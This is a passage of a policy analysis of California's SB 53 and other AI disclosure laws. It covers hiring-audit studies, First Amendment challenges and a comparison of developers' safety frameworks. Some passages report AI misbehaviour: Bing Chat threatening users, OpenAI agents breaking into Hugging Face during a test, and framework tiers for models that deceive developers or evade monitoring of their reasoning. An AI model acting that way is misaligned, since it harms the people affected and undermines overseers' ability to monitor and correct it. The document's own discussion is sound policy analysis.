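Suppose ten developers each have a different safety grade from 1 to 10. Each developer knows its own grade. Customers know only that the grades run from 1 to 10, and they pay more for safety. If nobody discloses, customers assume the average, 5.5, so the developers with grades 6 to 10 do better by publishing theirs. Customers now know that any silent developer has a grade between 1 and 5, which averages 3. The developers with grades 4 and 5 therefore publish too, and the average among the silent falls to 2. Then the developer with grade 3 publishes, followed by the one with grade 2. Only the worst developer stays silent, and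 customers can infer its grade.

Vague wording fails for the same reason. If a developer announces that its grade is "at least 4", customers assume it would have named a higher number if it could, so they treat the grade as a 4. If frontier AI worked like this, companies would gain nothing from boilerplate, and the state would not need to require disclosure or set standards to make it precise.

The model depends above all on claims being checkable. A seller may stay silent or speak vaguely, but it can't claim a 9 for a product that rates a 2, because the buyer could find out or a court would punish the lie. SB 53 does forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but safety has no agreed scale, so developers have no grade to report. A developer with poor safeguards and one with excellent safeguards can both truthfully write that their models stayed below their own thresholds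 for concern. Customers who can't tell the two apart have no reason to pay more for either model, so publishing doesn't help the safer developer or hurt the other one.

Customers must also know that the company has the information, because its silence is weaker evidence of a bad result if it might not have run the test. This can even give companies a reason not to test for a danger, since a company that has not tested has no damaging result to withhold.

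Publishing must be cheap as well, and admitting to a danger may cost a developer a great deal if somebody later sues.

The unravelling argument also requires customers to care about the grade. In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, the buyer bears the consequences of poor quality. But a person who uses a chatbot to write emails bears almost none of the risk that a stranger will use the same model to make a weapon, so there is little reason to expect that person to pay more for a safer model. The argument is therefore probably more reliable for ordinary product defects than for the catastrophes that SB 53 covers.

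### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's AI disclosure law, Local Law 144, has been in force long enough for researchers to study its results. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an annual independent audit for race and sex bias, post a summary online, and notify candidates.

The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects and divides it by the highest group's share. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, though this threshold is a rule of thumb. The city's law sets no minimum ratio. It goes further than SB 53 by requiring a specific measure and an outside auditor, but like SB 53 it lets a company publish a bad result and continue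 as before.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, sent 155 Cornell University students to look for audit reports and notices to candidates in autumn 2023. The students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and the researchers then checked their findings and wrote to the employers. They counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

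Wright and colleagues explained why applicants would be wrong to assume the worst about the other 373 employers, as the unravelling theory implies they should. An employer might have posted nothing because it used no such tool, had never heard of the law, had decided that its tool fell outside the law, or was still looking for an auditor. It might also have sent its notices by email, posted its audit somewhere obscure, or hidden a bad result. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, so they can't count the violations. The researchers called this problem null compliance.

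The city's definition of the tools made the problem worse. The law applies only if an employer relies solely on a tool's output, weighs it more than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its decisions. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

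There were signs that employers published selectively. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports fell below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market would fall below it. Several also said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios for two groups. A lawyer might well advise against publishing a low ratio, since it could serve as evidence in a federal discrimination case that would cost far more than the city's fines. Wright and colleagues stressed that their data could not prove selective publication.

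In a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, but 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two studies' results differ partly because the smaller one counted individual ratios, while the larger one counted audits with any low ratio. Still, many employers published unflattering numbers, which suggests that fear of lawsuits did not deter all of them.

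Gerchick and colleagues had more serious concerns about the contents of the audits. Because the law defines the impact ratio by comparison with the most successful group, no ratio should exceed 1. In 54% of the audits at least one did, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. In 83%, race or sex data was missing for some applicants. Employers may use test data when they lack enough real records, and in some of these audits the auditors assigned applicants random scores. One auditor stated that tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool.

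So a prescribed formula didn't by itself make the reports comparable. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, trace part of the problem to gaps in the city's rules, which don't specify whether the auditor should examine the software alone or the whole hiring decision, what access the auditor needs, or how to interpret the evidence.

The formula's defects bear on a common argument against early standards. For tools that score candidates, the city first proposed comparing the groups' average scores, then switched to comparing the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) argues that neither method can reliably detect bias, because each ignores most of the distribution. Suppose half the men and half the women score above the median, so the ratio is 1, but men hold all of the top 20 scores. An employer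 that interviews the top 20 will see no women. Filippi and colleagues worked for Holistic AI, a firm that sells these audits, but anyone can check the arithmetic. The city adopted the median method in its final rules, and employers have published numbers calculated that way ever since. Standards for frontier AI could go wrong in the same way, and more easily, because researchers understand hiring statistics much better than they understand how to measure how much a model helps someone build a weapon.

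State auditors called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in an audit published in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the postings of 32 companies and found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. The department relied on complaints from the public, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations.

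New York's low posting rate is probably a poor guide to compliance with SB 53. California's act applies to a few famous companies above fixed thresholds of computing power and revenue, and people would notice if one of them published no framework. Null compliance could still arise for models that a company trains and uses only in-house, because outsiders may not know they exist. The errors in the audits are more relevant. They occurred even though the law prescribed both the measure and an independent audit, and most stayed online until outsiders checked the documents one by one. Frontier developers' disclosures have more expert readers than an employer's careers page, but those readers can't see the underlying results.

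### Transparency washing

Some critics think weak disclosure does harm as well as achieving little. In *“Transparency-Washing” in the Digital Age*, Zalnieriute (2021) coined the term for a focus on transparency that draws attention away from the power and conduct of technology companies, using initiatives at IBM, Google and Facebook as examples. Her later chapter, *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State*, argues that procedural safeguards let officials appear to regulate "without actually prohibiting any practices or conduct", and that they make the companies look more legitimate than they are.

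CDT used the same term more narrowly, for token disclosures that place no burden on developers and produce no accountability. It thought the main harm was political, since lawmakers have limited time and will to spend on AI, and a badly designed disclosure rule can use up what a better proposal would need.

The numerical example shows how misplaced trust causes harm. Suppose legislators believe that a clean report comes from one test that exposes 80% of bad cases, but the developer chose the most favorable of eight such tests. The report then exposes only about 17% of bad cases. Legislators drop the rule when they see a clean report, and society's expected loss is about 10. With no report, they would have imposed the rule on everyone, and the loss would have been 7. A weak report does no harm if its readers know how weak it is, which is a good reason to require developers to disclose how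 many tests they ran and who chose them.

The claim that disclosure uses up political will is harder to test, but California is so far a counterexample. Newsom signed SB 813, the framework for independent assessments, a year after he signed SB 53. Zalnieriute would probably be unimpressed, because she counts audits and impact assessments among the procedural fixes that distract from substance. She wants laws that prohibit some uses of AI, higher taxes on the companies, and their break-up. Anyone who fully accepts her argument should expect independent assessment to disappoint too.

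## Two rival positions: binding limits now, or no mandate at all

SB 53 is based on the idea that developers will publish, the state will learn from what they publish, and the legislature will decide later whether to limit anything. Zalnieriute would impose limits now. So would many people who fear a catastrophe more than they fear corporate power, because they doubt that the state will have time to learn. Some companies, business associations and the Trump administration oppose even a duty to publish, which they consider too costly, too risky or unconstitutional. They would make publication voluntary.

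### Evidence as a reason to wait

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) cite that line alongside a letter to him from Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, which argued that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Casper et al. accept that policy needs evidence, but they object that a high enough demand for evidence amounts to a demand to do nothing, and that industries have long known this.

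The paper traces the tactic through the debates over acid rain and the ozone layer, as well as the working group's own examples, tobacco and climate change. It includes a quiz of three passages printed without their sources: one from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, one from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against climate action, and one from Lofgren's letter. The passages sound alike, but that can't show that Lofgren was wrong. An honest appeal to missing evidence sounds much like a cynical one, and the evidence against smoking by 1965 was far stronger than the evidence in 2024 that AI could help kill thousands of people.

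The paper also points out that five of the 17 people who wrote a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article did not list. The article's lead author, Rishi Bommasani, and one of the five, Fei-Fei Li, later worked on California's report. The article now carries a note that several authors have unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Readers deserved to know about those ties, but the California report recommended new duties for AI companies, which is hard to reconcile with a campaign of delay.

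A better argument is that the available evidence can leave out serious risks. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot for web browsing that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, as Casper and colleagues complain, never published an account of what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and there is no data on an unprecedented disaster before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986, and engineers discounted warnings partly because of its clean record. A vehicle with a one-in-ten chance of failing on each flight would still complete nine in a row 39% of the time.

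### Rules to adopt anyway

Casper and colleagues divide regulation into two kinds. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues think thin evidence can be a legitimate but not decisive reason to postpone substantive rules, and that it is the reason to adopt process rules.

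This puts Casper and colleagues much closer to the working group than their paper's title suggests. Both think the state should begin with rules that produce evidence, and that it need not wait for observed harm before writing them. They differ mainly in how much to ask for. The paper lists 15 measures, and SB 53 enacts about half of them at least in part, including risk assessments, security descriptions, whistleblower protection and incident reports. The law leaves out registering models with the government, reporting computing resources, documenting shutdown procedures and reporting regularly on a model's effects after release.

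It also leaves out the most unusual proposal from Casper and colleagues, which would let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the other side in a lawsuit can obtain the documents. Casper and colleagues cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 case over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, as one that Ford lost partly because of its internal communications. A duty to document would stop companies from protecting themselves by writing little down, and a court could then ask why one developer tested for a danger that another ignored. This might discourage the vague wording that SB 53's penalties encourage, since a vague framework would look bad beside a competitor's precise one.

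### If there is no time to learn

Supporters of SB 1047 wanted the law to require more than disclosure. In a 2024 joint letter, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation." Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now fighting a California disclosure law, also backed it. The bill would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, a rule that did not require the state to know which test was best.

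In 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, some developers joined those calling for mandatory rules or restraint. OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for coordination on the pace of progress. Neither proposal amounts to SB 1047's bar on dangerous releases, and companies could commit to Amodei's first steps on their own.

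The case for acting before the evidence is in depends on how bad the harm would be and how long the state would take to learn. The invented numbers used earlier illustrate this: a 30% chance that safeguards are bad, a loss of 40 if they are bad and the state does nothing, and a loss of 10 from a needless rule. Suppose a perfect report will settle the question, but a share *q* of either loss will occur before the state can act on the report.

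If the state waits for the report, its expected loss is 0.3 × 40 × *q*, or 12*q*. If it imposes the rule immediately and repeals it if the report is clean, its expected loss is 0.7 × 10 × *q*, or 7*q*. The temporary rule is better however short the delay. If nobody ever repeals the rule, the expected loss from imposing it is the full 7, and waiting is better as long as *q* is below about 0.58.

When the chance of bad safeguards is only 10%, waiting has an expected loss of 4*q* and the temporary rule 9*q*, so the state should wait. But that result depends on *L*, the loss from bad safeguards. The state should impose the temporary rule whenever the probability of bad safeguards is above 10/(*L* + 10), which is 20% when *L* is 40 and about 2.4% when *L* is 400. Two legislators can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether to act, because one of them imagines a much worse disaster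 or doubts that California would ever repeal a safety rule.

The calculation assumes that the rule works. If the state requires the wrong safeguard, it bears the burden of the rule and still suffers the disaster, and New York's hiring audits show how easily a regulator can choose a poor measure. SB 1047's general duty would have avoided choosing a measure, but developers would have known little in advance about what they had to do, because a court would have had to decide what counted as unreasonable, possibly after the harm.

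People who want limits now would have reason to reconsider if dangerous abilities arrived gradually, published reports warned of them well in advance, and the legislature acted on one of those warnings in time. They would also have reason to reconsider if developers kept expensive safeguards under heavy competition without being legally required to. Their case would be stronger if a report revealed a serious gap and nobody acted on it.

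### What compliance costs

Opponents of any mandate usually object first to its cost. If a developer needed ten full-time staff at $400,000 each to produce its framework, reports and summaries, it would spend $4 million a year. That is 0.8% of revenue for a company just above SB 53's $500 million threshold and 0.02% for one with $20 billion. Developers below the threshold are exempt from most of the duties. Casper and colleagues add that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most burdensome measures on their list, such as risk assessments and staged releases.

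The revenue threshold addresses the cost objection but reduces the law's coverage. A company with little revenue but a lot of investors' money can train a very capable model, and SB 53 requires it only to disclose basic facts and report incidents.

The objection that state laws differ is stronger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes duties similar to those in California's SB 53, but gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a safety incident. Other states may add their own definitions, and a company could have to pay lawyers to track small differences that make nobody safer. Still, disclosure duties combine more easily than most rules. A company can report every incident within 72 hours and publish one framework that covers both states' topics, but it could not obey two states that required incompatible safeguards. SB 53 also lets California accept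 federal incident reporting in place of its own if the federal rules are at least equivalent. Congress could solve the problem entirely by passing a national law.

### Trade secrets and help for attackers

xAI makes the fullest version of the trade-secret objection in its challenge to AB 2013, a California law in force since January 2026. The law requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, its rough size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reported the company's claim that the law would "eviscerate" trade secrets. xAI also argued that forced publication violates the Fifth Amendment by taking its property without compensation.

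According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026), Judge Jesus Bernal accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's description of its own too general, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their training data summaries. In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) compare the summary to an ingredient label and note that food manufacturers resisted nutrition labels for decades. A rare source of data may be worth more to a competitor than a list of ingredients, so the comparison doesn't settle xAI's claim. But xAI would have to identify such a source, at least to the court.

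This objection applies less to SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets, than to AB 2013, which instead exempts certain kinds of system, such as those for aircraft or national defence. But under SB 53 the company makes the first judgement about what to redact, and readers can't tell whether a redaction protects a method or hides something embarrassing.

Security redactions also address much of the worry about attackers. A document describing exactly how a company's monitoring worked would help someone evade it, while a statement that the company monitors for weapons requests helps very little. An attacker might use a high published score on a virology test to choose a model, but once a model is on sale, the attacker can learn the same thing by using it. The danger is greater for unreleased models, and under the act, summaries about those models go to the state in confidence. The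 state then has to keep them secure, because a thief would find a collection of them more useful than one company's public report.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak as well as its power to silence one, and a duty to publish a safety report compels speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts apply to such duties, and the choice of test often decides the case.

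| Test | What it covers | What the state must show | Example from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, without undue burden | Berkeley's notice about mobile-phone radiation survived (2019) |
| *Central Hudson*, or intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Reports of a company's own emissions will probably survive (2026) |
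| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech that is not commercial | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Platforms' reports on hate speech and misinformation will probably fail (2024) |

The most lenient test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about an Ohio lawyer whose ads said that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Court let the state require him to disclose the possible court costs because this was "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of his service.

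Courts have since made the "uncontroversial" requirement harder to satisfy. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply the lenient test to notices that California required of pregnancy centres, because they concerned abortion. Other courts then struck down cancer warnings for acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. These rulings are bad precedents for SB 53, since scientists disagree about AI catastrophes more than about most subjects.

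In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the owner of the platform formerly called Twitter challenged a California law that required large social media platforms to report to the Attorney General twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how much content they had flagged under each. The trial judge had called the required reports purely factual because platforms only had to describe any policies they already had. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, holding that the reports were not commercial speech. It applied strict scrutiny and found that the provisions probably violated the First Amendment. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the panel suggested that the state could require platforms to publish their existing policies, but not to address politically fraught topics under the state's categories.

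SB 53 also requires companies to describe their own policies under headings that the state chose. Those headings are less politically charged than hate speech, but a Ninth Circuit ruling on climate disclosure on 9 November 2026 may better show where SB 53 is legally vulnerable. California had passed one law requiring large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and another requiring companies with revenue above $500 million to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. The court let the state collect figures on emissions from a company's own operations and purchased energy, which it treated as factual commercial speech, as WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains. It found the risk reports probably unconstitutional because they required "subjective ideological assessments".

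A transparency report under SB 53 contains both facts, such as whether outside evaluators tested the model, and predictions, such as whether the model could materially contribute to 50 deaths. The climate court objected to making companies predict uncertain future conditions. California could reply that an AI developer assesses a product it built and sells, whereas the climate reports covered possible legislation, lawsuits and damage to reputation. It could add that SB 53 requires a summary of assessments the company made by its own methods. These distinctions are reasonable, but the people most at risk from a catastrophe are mostly not the developer's customers, so the state may struggle to show that the assessments are commercial speech.

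The climate ruling was preliminary, and the panel split two to one. Judge Mark Bennett, who also sat on the panel in *X Corp.*, would have blocked the requirement to disclose emissions figures too. According to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), he reasoned that information does not become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful.

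A victory for the objectors could backfire. The court thought the state had less restrictive ways to reduce emissions than compelling risk reports, and Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) lists direct regulation of emissions among them. The same reasoning applied to AI would steer California away from asking companies what they think of their models' risks and towards requiring safeguards.

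### xAI's challenge

xAI sued over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025. On 4 March 2026 Judge Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models. He thought they might well be factual and uncontroversial, but applied intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has rarely used the lenient test outside misleading advertising. He found that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later, but had not shown that it was likely to.

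On appeal, xAI argued that California had offered no interest beyond "consumer curiosity", and that this does not justify compelling speech (MLex, *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court*, 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argued in a brief supporting California that laws requiring accurate information about commercial products deserve a relaxed standard of review (summarised in Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). At the hearing on 18 November, the judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited recent rulings in favour of disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, 2026). The court had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*,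 2026).

A win for California would only partly help SB 53. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose what went into a model, which is similar to disclosing the emissions figures that the court accepted. A ruling upholding it could therefore protect SB 53's factual items but leave its risk assessments open to challenge.

### The federal preference for voluntary commitments

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, drew on several of these objections. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, including any that compel disclosure in breach of the First Amendment. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 stays in force unless Congress or a court displaces it. The order still left room for a federal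 mandate, since it asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the companies had agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The commitment to an auditor goes further than SB 53, which does not require one. But the accord is legally unenforceable and covers only the companies that chose to sign. Companies can revise it quickly, without waiting for a legislature, but they can also abandon it.

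Evidence could change some opponents' minds about a mandate, depending on their objection. Accounts from developers showing that compliance took little money and delayed no release should satisfy those who worry about cost. Several years in which nobody traced a theft or an attack to a published report should satisfy those who worry about secrets and attackers. Supporters of voluntary commitments would have to see a signatory quietly drop a promise, or a mandatory report reveal a danger that the company would otherwise have kept to itself. Someone who shares Judge Bennett's view of the First Amendment has no reason to be persuaded by any of this, because on that view even a useful report is compelled speech.

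## Have the first SB 53 disclosures told the public anything new?

Supporters of voluntary commitments might change their minds if a mandatory report revealed something the developer would otherwise have withheld. Developers began publishing documents under SB 53 in December 2025, so readers can now look for such a case by comparing these documents with what the same companies published before any law required it.

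### What developers published voluntarily

Anthropic published its first voluntary framework for extreme risks in September 2023, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). By early 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had frameworks too. Several developers also released a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and the safety tests they had run. Practice varied between developers, and Lawfare, a law and policy publication, expected SB 53 to formalise what a few already did and to require more from others, such as xAI, which had been criticised for opaque safety testing.

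The most systematic record of voluntary disclosure is an annual index that Rishi Bommasani, who later worked on the California report, launched with colleagues in October 2023. It gave companies a point for each of 100 items they disclosed adequately. Of these, 32 covered what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 33 covered the model itself and its risks, and 35 covered its distribution and use. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the team said it wanted to encourage openness as well as measure it, so it shared a goal with supporters of disclosure laws.

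| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Indicators | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Public sources that the team searched | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports that companies wrote for the index | Same 100 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies; the team's own search for six | Revised 100 | 40.7 | 95 |

The averages are hard to compare because the method changed each time. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) asked 19 companies to write reports about themselves, and 14 did. On average, each company disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators in its report, which explains much of the rise in the average score from 37 to 58. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) revised the indicators, adding questions about how companies acquire data and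 how people use their models, and scored xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. The team had to find the information itself for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI.

Part of the fall from 58 to 40.7 therefore comes from harder questions and new companies, but some companies also became less open. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, had disclosed in 2024 that training its model took 6 × 10^23 computing operations and at least 570,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. In 2025 it disclosed neither its computing nor its energy use. SB 53 would not have prevented this, because that model used less than a hundredth of the computing needed to count as a frontier model under the act.

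The index also gave little reason to expect much new information from SB 53. Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models and how the models affect the economy. The act requires companies to disclose almost nothing on these subjects. It focuses on risk, and companies already tended to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks.

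Companies often left out details outsiders would need to repeat those evaluations, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has seen the questions in training can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments, so a company can comply without fixing either problem.

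### xAI's numbers and OpenAI's tiers

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). xAI (2025) dated its framework 30 December. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a framework written for both SB 53 and the European Union's rules. xAI and OpenAI responded to SB 53 very differently in their documents.

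| Point of comparison | xAI, December 2025 | OpenAI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Two numbers: the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, described in words, with no published cut-off scores |
| Named tests | Four public tests of dangerous knowledge or skill, plus MASK and a test for flattery | None |
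| Outside evaluators | Refers to independent assessments of its models' hacking skills without naming the assessors; "may" give outside testers unredacted documents | "May" seek advice from outside experts, including independent evaluators |
| Internal use | One sentence, on reviewing risks such as evasion of oversight "before extensive rollout" | Covers internal use "in some cases", where a model might circumvent oversight |
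| What appears to be new | The sentence on internal use | Tiers for models that deceive their developer or act without authorisation |

The most specific passage in either document is xAI's condition for releasing a model, "maintaining an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". xAI wrote the queries with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Because xAI gave a number, readers can dispute it by calculating what it implies, which they couldn't do with a promise to answer such requests "rarely". If a model had a 1 in 20 chance of answering each attempt, independently of the others, someone who tried 14 times would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer. In practice, a model tends to refuse the same request repeatedly, and one answer is far from enough to build a weapon.

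xAI's other number is harder to defend. MASK is a public test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. Under xAI's rule, a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. This is the kind of self-chosen threshold that the critics of SB 53 had in mind.

xAI had already published both numbers in its voluntary *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. The SB 53 version sets no threshold for the other tests it names. xAI also allows for exceptions, writing that the benefits of releasing a model might outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies. Anyone with access to the model can run MASK, but the restricted queries come from an internal set, so outsiders can't check the first number.

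The least informative passage in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is probably "OpenAI implements appropriate safety mitigations to address the systemic risks stemming from our models". A company could write that whether it had excellent safeguards or hardly any. It is close to what a careful lawyer would write under a law that penalises broken promises.

Most of the document is better than that. OpenAI describes what a model in each tier could do. In biology, a tier 2 model could give someone with basic technical training meaningful help to create a known threat, and a tier 3 model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. These descriptions show what OpenAI is worried about, but not which test result would put a model in a given tier. OpenAI evidently has such cut-offs, since it says it compares results with performance levels "pre-determined" to suggest that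 a model may have reached a threshold. It could have published them, at least for tests whose scores would not help an attacker.

OpenAI took its biological tiers from its voluntary Preparedness Framework of April 2025, but more of the material in its loss-of-control tiers is new. OpenAI now defines a tier 2 model as one that can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests, including when the company monitors the model's written reasoning. The 2025 framework listed this kind of deception as a research area but set no threshold for it. OpenAI labels most of the new tiers exploratory and warns that they may change substantially. Even so, legislators can now see roughly where OpenAI would draw the line between a model that misbehaves when prompted and one that the company can't reliably monitor.

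The file containing xAI's framework also includes its summary of training data under AB 2013, the disclosure law that xAI had sued to block a day earlier. Most of the summary is very general. xAI writes that its training sets contain "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens", a token being a word or part of a word, and that it has the necessary rights to the data. The summary also lists when xAI began training each model. Grok 3, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast all have the same date, September 2024, which suggests that the later models build on the earlier one's training. xAI published this small but checkable fact because the state required dates.

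### Whether California can take the credit

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, introduced to help companies comply with the AI Act, asks developers for many of the same things as SB 53. When a company writes one document for both, it is hard to tell which rule led to a given paragraph, though some paragraphs refer specifically to the EU rules. OpenAI, for example, makes two promises under the EU rules but not under SB 53. For models subject to the AI Act, it promises to update a model's report if the basis for accepting the model's risks has been seriously undermined. Under the code, it promises a plan to correct any failure to follow its own framework.

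A change to Anthropic's framework also suggests European influence. In December the framework listed four concerns: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by a model, and loss of control. By July 2026 Anthropic (2026) had added harmful manipulation, meaning the use of AI to distort people's behaviour or beliefs. The EU code covers that risk, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not.

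Anthropic publishes its most detailed accounts of its own risks under its voluntary policy, which it keeps separate from the framework that California can enforce. Since February 2026, that policy has included Risk Reports, in which Anthropic explains why it thinks it can continue developing and releasing its models. It publishes one every three to six months, subject to outside review. SB 53 does not require the explanation or the review.

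The latest version of Google's safety framework also told outsiders something new. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent summary, describes two changes. Google now starts a proportionate assessment when a risk becomes significant, before the model reaches the level that Google considers critical. It also promises stronger security against insiders and well-funded criminals where misuse is the concern. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* cites Anthropic's SB 53 announcement in a footnote, so developers do read one another's compliance documents. But Google had been revising its framework since 2024 without any legal duty to do so, and might well have made the same changes anyway.

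SB 53 may still do some good by keeping information available. If OpenAI or Google had been about to stop publishing its safety framework, the act would have prevented a loss that nobody could observe. OpenAI's score on the transparency index fell 14 points between 2024 and 2025, and Meta's fell 29, which makes that worry plausible. But the index's questions were revised, which may explain part of those falls, and many of the questions cover subjects that the act doesn't address. Better evidence would be a developer that had stopped publishing safety information before 2026 and resumed because of the law. xAI comes closest, but it already had a framework, so the law's visible effect was to add the state's definition of catastrophic risk and a sentence on internal use.

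### What the state receives in confidence

Much of what SB 53 could reveal concerns models that companies use in-house, which they report on to California's Office of Emergency Services in confidential quarterly summaries. The office's annual report will cover safety incidents but need not mention these summaries, so the public may never find out whether officials learned anything from them.

The act also doesn't specify what a summary must contain beyond the results of the company's own risk assessments. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) try to fill that gap in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They focus on models that do "privileged tasks", such as writing training code, generating training data, or testing other models. They include models that the company also sells, because these may also be helping to build their successors. They sort the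 useful information into four groups.

| Group | Examples of what a developer should disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research and software engineering; the share of the company's in-house computing that goes to them |
| Usage | Which tasks they do; how long they run without a person steering them |
| Safeguards | How the company monitors them, and whether it has tried to fool its own monitors |
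| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; what the company will do if a model behaves badly |

Charnock and colleagues accept that some of this is sensitive. Disclosing a sudden shift of computing power towards internal work might provoke competitors to speed up, and a precise description of a monitoring system might help someone evade it. They propose a short public version and a fuller one for regulators or trusted evaluators. Developers would report again whenever internal use changes significantly or every 90 days, whichever comes first. A developer could produce the public version by redacting the quarterly summary it must already send the state.

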